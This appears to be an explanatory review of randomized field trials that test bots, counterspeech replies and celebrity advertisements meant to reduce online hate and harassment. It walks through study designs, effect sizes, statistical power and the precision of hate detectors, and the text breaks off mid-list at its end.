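# Field evidence on bots and automated replies meant to reduce online hate, harassment and misinformation

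## How automated interventions work and how field trials test them

An automated intervention is a message, prompt or label that software selects, sends or writes in response to what someone does online. Since about 2015, researchers, campaign groups and social media companies have used these interventions to discourage hate speech and harassment and to slow the spread of false claims. They try to change what people do next, whereas conventional content moderation removes posts or bans accounts. The target is the user whose behavior the intervention aims to change, and bystanders are other users who read the exchange. Some messages come from bots, which are accounts that post from software or a fixed script, and others appear as notices in a platform's interface. The most direct evidence on whether interventions work comes from field experiments, which are randomized trials on live platforms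 that measure what users do there.

An early trial of this kind ran on Twitter, now X, in August and September 2015. A search program found men who had tweeted a racist slur at another user. Within a day, some of them received a reply from a stranger with a cartoon portrait, reminding them that such language hurts real people. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) counted how often these men used the slur over the following weeks and compared them with similar men who had received no reply.

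### Detect, assign, deliver, measure

Most studies in this field repeat the four steps of that exchange, though they automate them to different degrees. Munger first searched for tweets that contained one particular slur and were addressed to another account. A program then checked each author's most recent 1,000 tweets against a list of offensive words, and Munger kept only users who swore or used slurs in at least 3% of them, the cutoff for the most offensive quarter of a random sample of accounts. He read the profiles himself and dropped pairs of users who seemed to be joking with friends. He then randomly chose who would receive a reply and from which kind of account. Munger called these accounts "bots", but he operated them by hand. Finally, he compared each user's daily slur count with that user's count over the two months before.

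Software can carry out every step of an intervention. For *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) built a system that read new comments on the discussion site Reddit, flagged insults and posted one of 35 prepared replies. Messages can also be delivered well after their recipients are identified. For *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) identified 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate. Months later, they began showing about half of these users video advertisements in which celebrities asked people to stop.

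The messages rest on different ideas about why people misbehave:

- Social disapproval tells the target that other people find the behavior unacceptable, which should matter most when he cares what those people think.
- Appeals to empathy ask him to consider the person on the receiving end, or to remember being attacked himself.
- A threat of punishment, such as a warning that the platform may suspend the account, raises the expected cost of the next offense.
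- A correction supplies evidence that a particular claim is false.
- An accuracy prompt makes people think about whether news is true without correcting any particular claim, on the theory that many share things without asking themselves.
- Friction interrupts a user before posting, for example with a notice that the draft looks abusive, and gives him a moment to reconsider.

Automated interventions against hate and harassment usually take the form of counterspeech, a reply that objects to hateful or abusive speech without removing it. A trial can establish that such a reply changed behavior without showing why. For *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (2025), Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues sent empathetic replies to people who had posted xenophobic tweets. They point out that people might respond because the message persuaded them or because bystanders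 stopped rewarding them with likes. The two explanations imply different behavior in places where nobody objects.

Where a study takes place also limits what it can establish. In a survey experiment, recruited participants who know they are in a study look at sample posts and report what they would do. Researchers control every word the participants see, but what people say they would share may differ from what they actually share. Outside researchers who experiment on a live platform can observe real behavior, but they have much less control. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that these researchers work with the tools open to any user, such as replies, direct messages and advertisements, and often cannot see what people were exposed to or what they did in private. Platform companies can randomize almost anything and observe nearly all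 of it, but outside researchers can join those experiments only when a company agrees.

### What random assignment adds

To measure the effect of a reply, researchers need to know what its targets would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They can instead choose at random which users receive the reply and compare them with those who do not. The two groups will be alike on average in temper, politics and even traits that no one measured, so any later difference between them comes from the reply or from chance.

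The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at that threshold. About one in twenty tests of messages with no effect will still produce a significant result, so a trial with several messages and several outcomes is more likely to produce at least one false positive. Researchers guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and by adjusting p-values for the number of tests. One of the empathetic messages that Gennaro and colleagues tested led more users to delete their tweets, but adjustment raised the p-value from 0.013 to 0.052, just above the threshold for significance.

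Researchers cannot ensure that everyone assigned a message reads it. In the Nigerian campaign, X's advertising system showed the video to only 45.8% of the users in the treatment group. Jahani and colleagues compared everyone assigned to the campaign with everyone assigned to control. Comparing users who saw the video with those who did not would have been misleading, since users who see more advertisements probably also spend more time on the platform and post more of everything. The difference between the assigned groups, called the intention-to-treat effect, was a 2.5% reduction in hate posts.

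If the campaign changed nothing for assigned users who never saw the video, the whole 2.5% reduction came from the 45.8% who did. The effect on those viewers was then 2.5 divided by 0.458, or about 5.5%. The 2.5% figure is the better guide for a government considering paying for a similar campaign, because the government's advertisements will also miss many people.

Asking for consent changes who a trial compares. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited about 7,400 Reddit users with recently removed toxic comments to talk to a chatbot, and 893 agreed. The researchers randomized users only after they agreed, so the control group also consisted of willing participants. This allows a fair comparison among the 12% who agreed but gives no estimate for the other 88%, who may well include the users moderators worry about most.

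### Effect sizes and backfire

Studies measure different outcomes, such as slurs per day, deleted tweets or links to unreliable news sites. To compare them, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how much users differ from one another on it. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, 5.1% of control users deleted their xenophobic tweet, against 8.7% of those who received an empathetic reply. Deletion is a yes-or-no outcome, so its SD is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of users who deleted their tweet. Roughly 7% did so overall, which gives an SD of about 0.26. Dividing the difference between the groups, 0.036, by 0.26 gives 0.14 SD, the effect the researchers report.

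The same result can seem large or small depending on the units. Deletions rose by 70%, an increase of 3.6 percentage points, or one additional deletion for every 28 replies. An effect of 0.14 SD is small by the usual standards of psychology, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what a reply costs and how much harm the deleted tweet would have done.

Backfire means a measured change for the worse compared with no intervention. A message that has no effect, or that helps less than another message, has not backfired. Hostile answers alone do not show backfire either. Of the 418 answers that targets wrote to the counterspeech in the same trial, 180 repeated the xenophobic point or attacked the account that had replied to them. Control users had no reply to answer, so this number cannot show whether counterspeech made anyone more hostile overall. Testing that requires comparing how much xenophobic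 material the two groups posted afterwards.

Munger found a case that meets the definition. Among users who showed their name or face on their profiles, those who received the reply from an account with a black avatar and few followers used the slur 0.28 times a day more than the controls did over the following week. Munger had expected a small decrease. Only 84 users showed their name or face, and they were split across five conditions, with about 17 in each. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that such replies provoke people in general.

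### Anger that would have passed anyway

Nearly all interventions in this field select people at the moment of an offense, so before-and-after comparisons are prone to regression to the mean. Suppose a man posts two insults in an ordinary week and six in a bad one. A detector is more likely to catch him in a bad week, and the week after he will probably be back to about two, whether or not anyone replied to him. A researcher who compares the two weeks will credit the reply with a two-thirds reduction. A control group solves this problem if its members also entered the study by committing the offense. They will calm down too, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the reply.

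When researchers cannot randomize, or think it would be wrong to, they use a quasi-experiment, which infers cause from a cutoff, a delay or a matched comparison. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied whether users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, behave better after moderators remove one of their comments. The researchers did not want moderators of a well-run forum to start deleting comments at random. A simple before-and-after analysis of 2,752 removals found that users swore less afterwards.

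Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that many of these users had simply been at their angriest when they wrote the offending comment and would have calmed down anyway. To separate this from the effect of removal, they used delays in moderation. In about 40% of cases, moderators removed the comment more than two hours after it was posted, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers paired each user who had just had a comment removed with one whose comment would be removed slightly later. In this comparison, swearing still trended downward, but the fall was no longer statistically significant. A fall in further rule-breaking remained, so removal seems to have had some effect of its own.

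The method works only if the delay is unrelated to how a user was behaving. If moderators act faster when someone is especially abusive, the paired users differ from the start. The researchers therefore chose pairs with delays as close as possible and checked that both groups had behaved alike before the removal. A toxicity cutoff allows a similar comparison. When a platform acts on every post that scores above the cutoff, posts just above and just below it are nearly the same, so differences in what follows come mostly from the action.

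Matched comparisons are usually weaker evidence than randomized trials. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* applies matching and time-series analysis to more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions to estimate what follows different styles of counterspeech that ordinary users chose to write. Matching can balance the features of a conversation that researchers can measure, but a person who offers a plain opinion without insults may also have joined a conversation that was calmer in ways no variable captures.

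### Accounts that disappear

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they can become less comparable if users drop out of the data at different rates or for different reasons. Abusive accounts are prone to this attrition because platforms suspend them and their owners delete them or make them private. Between selecting participants and finishing their Nigerian trial, Jahani and colleagues lost 7,018 of 80,154 accounts, about 9%. A third of these had become inactive before the campaign started. The researchers found no significant difference in losses between treatment and control, which is the first thing to check in any such trial, but groups with similar losses can still lose users for different reasons.

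Munger's trial was small enough that individual users leaving could affect the results. Between 4% and 18% of users in each group stopped tweeting publicly before they had posted 25 more tweets, and he could not tell who had deleted their accounts and who had been banned by Twitter. He counted their later use of the slur as zero because people who no longer tweet no longer harass anyone on Twitter. But if a reply made someone so angry that he earned a ban, this method would count that as a success. Munger therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that the missing users had kept using the slur as often as before. The largest effect in the first week barely changed, from 0.26 fewer slurs a day to 0.25.

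### Three outcomes that look like one

Reports of success can mean that a user deleted a post, posted less, or posted less hatefully. Suppose a user writes 100 posts a month, ten of them hateful. If he deletes one after a reply and carries on as before, the trial records a deletion but no change in habits. If he loses interest in the platform and writes 50 posts, five of them hateful, the number of hateful posts has halved but their share is still 10%. He has become more civil only if he still writes 100 posts and five are hateful, which halves both the number and the share.

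Real trials show the same divergences. The replies sent by Gennaro and colleagues increased deletions, but the estimated reduction of 0.084 SD in the share of xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). In Nigeria, hate posts fell by 2.5% and all posts fell by 4.6%. The difference between those two figures was not significant either, but the results provide no evidence that treated users' remaining posts were less hateful. The campaign seems to have made people post less. Other users still benefit because they see less hate, but a platform that earns money from activity may see the decline as a cost. The results also provide little evidence that the video changed minds.

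To distinguish between these possibilities, Foote and colleagues tracked six outcomes, including the average toxicity of a user's comments, the proportion that were toxic, the total number of comments and whether moderators removed another comment within four weeks. Hemphill and colleagues analyzed both the number of insults and insults as a percentage of all comments.

Outcomes can also depend on one another because of how they are recorded. Gennaro and colleagues recorded zero likes for any tweet that its author had deleted, so some of the fall in likes they observed follows from the deletions and is not separate evidence that bystanders withdrew their approval. A count of one slur will also miss someone who switches to another. Munger checked for this and found that adding other anti-black terms made no substantive difference, mainly because his subjects seldom used them. None of these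 measures captures private messages, activity on other platforms or what a person believes.

### When the control group sees the message

The comparison between groups assumes that a message to one user does not affect the others. This assumption often fails on a social network, a problem researchers call interference. A control user may read a public reply to somebody else, or notice that his friends have stopped passing on a certain kind of joke. If the message helps and some of its effect reaches the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the effect. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate experiments on live platforms as weak on what they call experimental isolation. They attribute this to the features that make the experiments realistic, such as replies, reposts and ranking systems that respond to other users' activity.

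Some interventions are less likely than others to affect users outside the treatment group. In 2015, only the target and people who clicked on the target's tweet could see Munger's replies, and the Reddit system posted at most one reply per thread. Jahani and colleagues sorted their participants into 4,253 clusters of users who often mentioned one another, and assigned whole clusters to treatment or control so that most of a person's contacts were in the same group. They then reversed each individual's assignment with a probability of 18%, which gave some control users many treated contacts and others few. They compared the two and found no spillover (p = 0.77). This is only mildly reassuring, because just 3.39% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the trial, so participants had few opportunities to influence one another.

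### Rare offenses and false alarms

A bot that reprimands people for insults needs to identify those insults accurately. Hemphill and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to detect insults and tested it on 547 comments. It caught 60% of the insults, a measure called recall, and wrongly flagged about 8% of the other comments. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 88%, which seems safe enough for automatic replies.

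But half of the comments in the test set were insults. Ordinary conversation contains far fewer, and precision depends heavily on that proportion, known as the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of innocent comments that the detector flags, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If 50 of 1,000 comments are insults, a detector that catches 60% of insults and wrongly flags 8% of other comments will catch 30 insults and raise 76 false alarms. Only 30 of its 106 flags are correct, a precision of about 28%, so nearly three out of four replies would go to people who had insulted no one. Precision is low because other comments far outnumber insults, and the same detector would be more precise if insults made up a larger share of the comments.

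| Share of comments that are insults | Insults caught per 1,000 comments | Innocent comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 40 | 88% |
| 5% | 30 | 76 | 28% |
| 1% | 6 | 79 | 7% |

Hemphill and colleagues' system replied only if a comment was flagged by this machine-learned detector and also passed a rule-based filter, which looked for an insulting word grammatically tied to "you". Their published accuracy figures cover only the detector, so the precision of the combined system is unknown. To restore precision to 88% at a base rate of 5%, the filter would have had to remove about 95% of the false alarms without losing any real insults.

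*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Hate speech made up 0.7% of posts on average and less than 2% in every language and country. The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on these tweets and on the data sets that academics normally use. The mean score for average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the representative tweets. One common error was flagging crude but non-hateful language as hate. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier and some were small models, so newer systems should make fewer such mistakes. But when only 0.7% of posts are hateful, even a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of the other posts will produce more false alarms than hits.

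To avoid contacting the wrong people, trials require more than one sign that a user has been abusive. Foote and colleagues contacted a user only if moderators or a forum's automatic rules had removed a comment and a separate classifier had given it a high toxicity score. Jahani and colleagues required at least two posts, reposts or likes of strongly hateful content, and a manual check of 50 of the users they selected found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. The remaining errors tend to bring a trial's measured effect closer to zero, since a message against hate can do little to reduce hate in someone who posts none. They also harm the people who are wrongly rebuked, which a count of slurs does not measure.

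### How many users a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of users needed in each group, or arm, is about

n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD. The constant has a simple origin. When both groups contain n users, the difference between their averages has a standard error, its typical chance fluctuation, of √(2/n) SD. The estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so in 80% of trials, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.80², or about 15.7, over d².

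The number of users a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, d, so halving the effect quadruples that number. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) requires about 390 users per arm, 0.1 SD about 1,570, and 0.05 SD about 6,280. If an advertisement reaches only 45.8% of the people assigned to it, the intention-to-treat effect shrinks to 45.8% of the effect on those reached, and the trial needs nearly five times as many users. If earlier posting accounts for half of the variation between users, adjusting for it halves the required number.

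With about 48 users in each arm, Munger's trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.57 standard deviations (SD), before any gain from adjusting for earlier slur use. In a trial that size, an estimate has to reach about 0.4 SD to be significant. If the true effect of a reply were 0.1 SD, the trial would usually fail to detect it, and any significant reduction it found would be at least four times the true effect. Striking results from early, small trials therefore tend to shrink when the trials are repeated with more users.

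Comparing two messages is harder still, because when both work a little, the difference between them is smaller than the effect of either. Gennaro and colleagues divided 2,102 xenophobic tweets among five conditions. Equal groups would have had about 420 users each, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.19 SD. The researchers found no significant differences between their three empathetic messages, and they caution that their sample gave little power to detect small ones.

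## Public disapproval, and why it matters who seems to be speaking

A man who tweets a racist slur at a stranger already knows that many people object to the word, but a reply may still change his view of what his own group accepts. According to the theory behind such replies, people learn what their group tolerates by watching how its members react, and they keep applying that standard when the group is not there. Someone who sees slurs pass without comment every day will conclude that his circle accepts them. A reply is stronger evidence against that conclusion when it comes from someone like himself, because criticism from an outsider only shows him what outsiders think.

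The speaker's status should matter for a similar reason. People copy the members whom others look up to, so an objection from a prominent member is a better sign of what the group thinks. In high-school studies that Munger draws on, efforts to reduce prejudice worked better when they came from students whom others looked to.

A single reply may also have little effect. Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, about what people approve of or punish, from descriptive norms, about what people do. A reply shows that someone disapproves of the slur, but the slur stays on the page with everyone else's, as evidence that people use it. In one of the experiments Munger reviews, social pressure also seemed to change attitudes more when a norm was unclear, and few norms in the United States are clearer than the one against this slur. He considered its users a "hard case" because they must have known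 they were harassing someone.

### Four senders and one message

Munger varied the sender and kept the words the same. Every reply began "Hey man" and then gave the reminder about real people. Half of the accounts had a white avatar and half a black one, with the same face and professional clothes, and names that readers would associate with white or black men. Within each half, some accounts had at most ten followers and others had between 500 and 550, which Munger had bought. He filled their timelines with harmless remarks and news stories. The method depends on the target believing in a person who does not exist, which is an ethical problem. The disguise worked, however, and only three of the 242 users in the trial accused an account of being a bot.

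Munger meant all the subjects to be white men, so that the white accounts, but not the black ones, would belong to their group. He had also planned a trial on misogynist abuse, but he gave it up because so many people used the search terms affectionately with friends that he could not pick out the harassers.

Before collecting any data, Munger predicted that the white account with many followers would have the largest effect and the black account with few followers the smallest. The first half of the prediction held. Over the following week, the 50 users who received a reply from the white account with many followers used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjustment for their earlier use. The other three kinds of account produced smaller reductions, none statistically significant. He estimates that the successful replies prevented 186 uses of the slur in a month.

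The effect faded quickly. The reduction averaged 0.26 slurs a day per user in the first week, 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could not detect it. The longer averages understate how fast it faded because they include the first week. The total reduction was about 1.8 slurs per user after one week and 2.2 after two, so the second week contributed only about 0.4, or 0.06 a day, less than a quarter of the first week's rate. The monthly figure implies roughly the same rate for the rest of the month.

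Munger suspects that the first week's results would have been even better if some users had not retaliated. About 30% answered the reply, some with more slurs. The rate and hostility of the answers did not differ by sender, and users directed the slur at the white accounts about as often as at the black ones. These answers give no evidence that criticism from a white sender carried more authority.

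### Comparing the senders with each other

Munger concluded that the reply worked only when its sender was both white and well followed. But he compared each of the four kinds of reply with no reply, not with each other. Only one clearly beat the control group, which is weaker evidence for his conclusion than if it had beaten the other three. Those three also showed reductions, so the best reply's advantage over any of them was smaller than its 0.26 advantage over no reply, and with only 44 to 51 users per group, the trial had little power to detect it.

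The idea that race and followers matter only in combination is harder to establish. Testing it requires estimating how much extra followers help a white sender, minus how much they help a black one. That estimate contains the random variation of four groups instead of two, so its variance is twice as large. Suppose the best reply reduces slurs by 0.2 SD and the other three by 0.1 SD. By the statistical power formula given earlier, telling the best reply from one of the others would take about 1,570 users per group, and confirming the combination would take about 3,140, compared with the around 48 per group that Munger had.

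His design also made the effect of race hard to interpret. The slur attacks black people, so a black sender was both an outsider to the target's group and a member of the group the target had just insulted. A weak response to that sender might reflect contempt for black people, whatever the target thought of outsiders in general. Users could also see the sender's follower count only if they clicked through to the profile, which would make the effect of status look smaller than it was.

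Among the 158 users who showed neither name nor face, the white account with many followers reduced slurs by 0.34 a day in the first week. Among the 84 others, no reply reduced slurs, and the increase described earlier appeared in one group. Munger had expected anonymous users to care less about the norms of their community. The results fit the social identity model of deindividuation effects better. It predicts that anonymous people think of themselves less as individuals and more as group members, and so follow the group's norms more closely.

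But these 158 were also the users whose race was hardest to establish. Any effect of the sender's being white appeared among men who had posted no photograph or name that Munger could use to confirm that they were white. As he points out, they had also chosen to be anonymous, and whatever led them to do so may explain their response better than anonymity itself.

In October 2016, in the last weeks of the US presidential campaign, Munger ran another trial, published in 2021 as *Don't @ Me*. This one targeted partisans who abused their opponents on Twitter, and compared replies that made a moral appeal with replies that did not. No message had a detectable effect on the first day. Over the first week, the moral messages reduced incivility more than the non-moral ones did. The response again depended on how anonymous the user was, which is some reason to take the earlier split seriously. But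 the trial tested the content of the replies, not whether a white man with 500 followers is a better person to send them.

### Borrowing a religious authority

A sender who lacks standing can cite someone who has it. *#No2Sectarianism* (Siegel and Badaan, 2020) tested this on Arabic-language Twitter in February 2018. The study selected 957 users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims, such as "Rejectionist", which implies that Shia have abandoned true Islam. About two-thirds of them were in the Gulf states. The replies came from an invented user, Mohammed Ahmed, whose identity was meant to match that of the users.

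The researchers sent each user one of five messages or, in the control group, no reply. Each group had around 160 users. One message invoked no shared identity. Two invoked an identity that the target shared with Shia, either as Arabs or as Muslims, and two more combined these appeals with an endorsement by elites. The table gives the change in the number of anti-Shia tweets per user, relative to the change in the control group.

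| Message | Day 1 | Days 2–7 | Days 8–14 | Days 15–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared identity | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.79 | −1.66 |
| Arab identity | +0.07 | +0.12 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Arab identity, endorsed | +0.24 | +0.07 | −0.56 | −0.46 |
| Muslim identity | +0.01 | −0.42 | −0.22 | +1.38 |
| Muslim identity, endorsed | −0.95 | −1.63 | −2.82 | −6.41 |

Only the endorsed religious message had a significant effect, and it had one in every period. Multiplying each p-value by 20, a crude correction for the 20 estimates in the table, leaves the effect significant in every period except days 2–7. The evidence that the messages differed in effect is also far stronger than in Munger's trial. Over days 15–30, users who received the endorsed religious message posted 7.8 fewer anti-Shia tweets, relative to their earlier posting, than those who received the religious appeal alone, a gap more than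 four times its standard error.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A reduction of 6.4 tweets exceeds the 4.9 that the average user had posted in the matching period before the trial. This is partly because posting in the control group rose by 1.8. The counts were also very uneven. The median user had posted three anti-Shia tweets in the previous 30 days, and one user had posted 350, so a few heavy users who happened to land in the same group could shift its average a long way. Siegel and Badaan therefore also fitted a model designed for uneven counts, with an adjustment for earlier posting. Its coefficients are negative, so they must be read as logarithms, and they imply between 52% and 75% fewer anti-Shia tweets, depending on the period. These would still be very large effects for a single tweet from a stranger.

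The share of users' tweets that contained anti-Shia slurs fell by 12 percentage points in the last period, relative to the control group, so users were not simply tweeting less. The effect did not fade within the month, whereas the one in Munger's trial did. By the end of the month, 162 users had dropped out of the data, but counting the missing accounts as posting nothing reduces the estimate only from 6.4 to 5.2.

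Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders act as social referents, people others look to when learning what behavior is acceptable. That fits the theory, but the message may also have worked as an argument. Learning that religious authorities condemn sectarian insults gives a believer a reason to stop, even if he doesn't care what his friends think. Both explanations concern the authority that the message cites. The trial can't estimate how much the sender's own identity mattered, because Mohammed Ahmed sent every version.

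The two researchers also ran a survey experiment with 500 adults in Lebanon. The same combination of religious identity and elite endorsement led participants to rate sectarian tweets less favorably, but it did not significantly reduce their stated willingness to share them. The survey supports the choice of message, though the participants were ordinary citizens and perhaps few of them regularly posted slurs.

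### Where the target's friends stand

If people take their norms from their group, plain disapproval should work best on someone whose friends might agree with it. Siegel and Badaan split their sample at the median number of friends who posted anti-Shia content. On the first day, the message that invoked no shared identity reduced anti-Shia tweets by 0.88 among users with few such friends and increased them by 0.64 among users with many. Both estimates were significant, and the increase meets the definition of backfire. The endorsed religious message reduced anti-Shia tweets in both halves.

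The theory predicts this pattern, but the data could have produced many others. The study's appendix covers nine overlapping subgroups, including five cutoffs for the number of followers a target had. With five messages and four periods, that makes 180 estimates. About nine of them would be significant by chance if no message had any effect, and more if a chance result in one subgroup recurred in overlapping ones. The increase among users with many anti-Shia friends was no longer significant after the first day.

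The endorsed religious message had a significant effect in the Gulf states but no significant effect in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. The researchers suggest that criticism on Twitter cannot outweigh daily exposure to sectarian war, though they note that the conflict-zone sample was small, at 183 users. The estimates for days 15–30 were almost identical, at 6.7 fewer tweets in the Gulf and 6.2 fewer in the conflict zones. The data are too sparse to show whether the message works in a war, but they give little sign that it fails there.

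### Celebrities at scale

The Nigerian campaign had people of considerable status deliver its message. Jahani and colleagues recorded a 42-second video with seven entertainers, among them a Yoruba comedian, an Igbo actress, two Hausa film stars and an Edo rapper. Viewers from any of the country's three largest ethnic groups would see one of their own object to ethnic hate alongside people from the other groups. The performers also said that such hate "contributes to violence and makes us all less safe", so the video combined disapproval with an argument about consequences.

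X delivered the video as an advertisement between November 29, 2023 and April 17, 2024, and the 17,650 users it reached saw it an average of about 52 times each. The 2.5% reduction in hate posts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 4.9%. Before the campaign, the average participant posted or reposted hateful content 3.9 times a month, so a 2.5% reduction would mean about one fewer hateful post per user every ten months. Original posts fell by 1.3% and reposts by 2.6%.

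Users whose earlier posts contained a higher share of hate seemed to respond less. Hate posts fell by 3.2% among users below the median share and by 1.9% among those above it, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The difference could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that celebrities had special influence over the most committed users.

The researchers also tested whether the video changed how far hate spread. They chose 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts participants had often shared, and measured what percentage of each account's audience had been assigned to see the video. This percentage varied by chance because assignment was random. For every additional percentage point, participants shared the account's hateful posts 2.9% less. People outside the trial shared them 2.1% less, but this estimate was not statistically significant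 (p = 0.075).

The study's most striking number, a reduction of about 53% in reposts of hate from such accounts, is extrapolated from these figures. A 2.9% decline, repeated for each of about 26 percentage points, compounds to roughly that amount. The calculation assumes that the same proportional decline holds down to an audience with no treated users. Such audiences must have been rare, since the researchers picked accounts that drew at least 37% of their reposts from participants, and half of the participants were in the treatment group. The effect also appeared mainly in accounts that posted relatively little. Jahani and colleagues think X's ranking system showed these accounts' posts to fewer people once engagement fell. If so, a message about norms reduced the spread of hate among outsiders without changing any outsider's view of what is acceptable.

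Their claim that 75% of the direct effect lasted another four months needs similar care. They pooled all users and measured how well a change in someone's posting during the campaign predicted the change afterwards, rather than comparing the treatment and control groups after the campaign. A control user who lost interest in X in December and stayed away until August raises this figure, although he never saw the video. The 75% measures how long changes in posting habits tend to last, whatever caused them. It equals the persistence of the campaign's effect only if changes caused by the video last as long as other changes.

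In the two months before the first advertisement, treated users already appeared to have posted slightly less than the control group. The researchers attribute this to users deleting recent posts after seeing the video, and excluded those months from the baseline for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, but a small chance difference between the groups would look much the same.

Every treated user saw celebrities, so the campaign's results can't be used to estimate how much fame added. Ordinary Nigerians reading the same words might have been as effective. An unrelated advertisement shown 52 times might also have worked as well, if the reduction came from people growing tired of X and posting less of everything. Separating these possibilities would require additional groups, and the researchers call for trials that compare different messengers. None of the three later trials repeated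 Munger's comparison of white and black senders with many or few followers, and some subsequent tests of replies on Twitter and X found no effect.

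## Appeals to empathy and calls for calm

Disapproval gives people a reason to stop only if they care what their critics think of them. An appeal to empathy gives them another reason, which is that their words hurt someone. In principle, it can reach people whose friends share their prejudices, and it does not need an audience, because the person they insulted is hurt whether or not anyone else is watching.

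The main technique is perspective-taking, which means imagining a situation as someone else experiences it. *Perspective-Taking Increases Willingness to Engage in Intergroup Contact* gives one explanation of why this reduces prejudice. People who imagine themselves in another person's place apply what they know about themselves to that person, so their ideas of themselves and the other person overlap and they stereotype less. The benefit can extend to the person's whole group. This matters online because someone who insults one stranger may well insult others.

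The best-known evidence comes from door-to-door canvassing. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) found that a single conversation of about ten minutes in South Florida, in which canvassers encouraged people to take the perspective of others, reduced prejudice for at least three months. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) distinguished perspective-getting, which tells people an outsider's story, from analogic perspective-taking, which asks them to compare an outsider's experience with something that happened to them. In three field studies, the stories alone worked as well as stories with added prompts to make that comparison.

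Appeals to empathy may work less well in social media replies, which are only a sentence or two long, come from a stranger, and appear in public just after an outburst. In an experiment in *Helpful Only in the Abstract?*, empathizing during a live exchange with a member of another group led the more prejudiced participants to disparage that person, apparently because they began to worry about how the other group saw them. *It's All About the Self* attributes such results to threat, arguing that taking someone's perspective backfires when it makes a person feel badly judged. A public reply to a racist tweet could easily have that effect. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* found in the laboratory that people who had just read hate speech were less able to take another person's perspective, whatever group that person belonged to. If this holds outside the laboratory,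 the heaviest users of hateful forums may also be the hardest to reach.

Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, complain that some studies don't make clear whether "empathy" means empathy for the victim or for the person who wrote the abuse. The first might lead to a reply like "That hurts people", and the second to one like "I can see you're upset." Appeals to empathy also overlap with disapproval, and Munger's reminder about real people did some of both.

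### Empathy, warnings and jokes

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of reply to people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in English in the winter of 2020–21. The first appealed to empathy; one version told users that it "really hurts" African Americans to see such language. The second reminded users that friends and family could see the tweet. The third was a picture of an animal with a caption such as "It's time to stop tweeting." The researchers ranked candidate tweets by how negative the wording was, read down from the most negative, and found 65 to 115 suitable tweets a day. Six human-run accounts that revealed no gender, ethnicity or nationality posted the replies within 24 hours.

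The analysis covers 1,350 users: 259 assigned to empathy, 269 to the warning, 284 to humor and 538 to no reply. Empathy raised the probability that a user deleted the original tweet by 8.4 percentage points, or 0.21 SD (p = 0.009, or 0.053 after adjustment for the number of outcomes). The effect sizes in points and SD imply that about a fifth of users across the trial deleted the tweet (SD = 0.40), so a large minority of these tweets would have been deleted without any reply.

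The effect on later behavior is less certain. Over the next four weeks, users in the empathy group posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group, a reduction of 0.10 SD (p = 0.056, adjusted p = 0.112). The clearest change in posting, as in Nigeria, was that they posted less overall, with about 92 fewer tweets than the control group. The researchers had preregistered the share of tweets that were xenophobic as their outcome and found no significant effect on it. They added the separate counts afterwards.

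*Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary on the website of the Immigration Policy Lab, the research group behind the trial, gives as its headline figure a reduction of around one-third in these users' racist or xenophobic comments. This is the same estimate of 1.3 fewer tweets, expressed as a share of the average of roughly four. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about two-thirds to no change. The standard deviation was around 13 tweets, more than three times the average, so a small number of prolific users had a lot of influence on the result.

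Neither the warning nor the joke had a consistent effect. A joint test across outcomes found a significant effect for empathy (p = 0.017) but not for humor (p = 0.285) or the warning (p = 0.633). A small online experiment reviewed by Schirch and colleagues offers some support for the humor result. In it, a humorous video about hate was no more effective than a serious one, and in some cases it made viewers quicker to react to hateful content.

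### Three ways to ask for empathy

The trial had no group that received plain disapproval, so it could not show whether empathy added anything to being told off by a stranger. Gennaro and colleagues included one when they ran a second trial a year later, mostly on users in the United States. They also split empathy into three versions:

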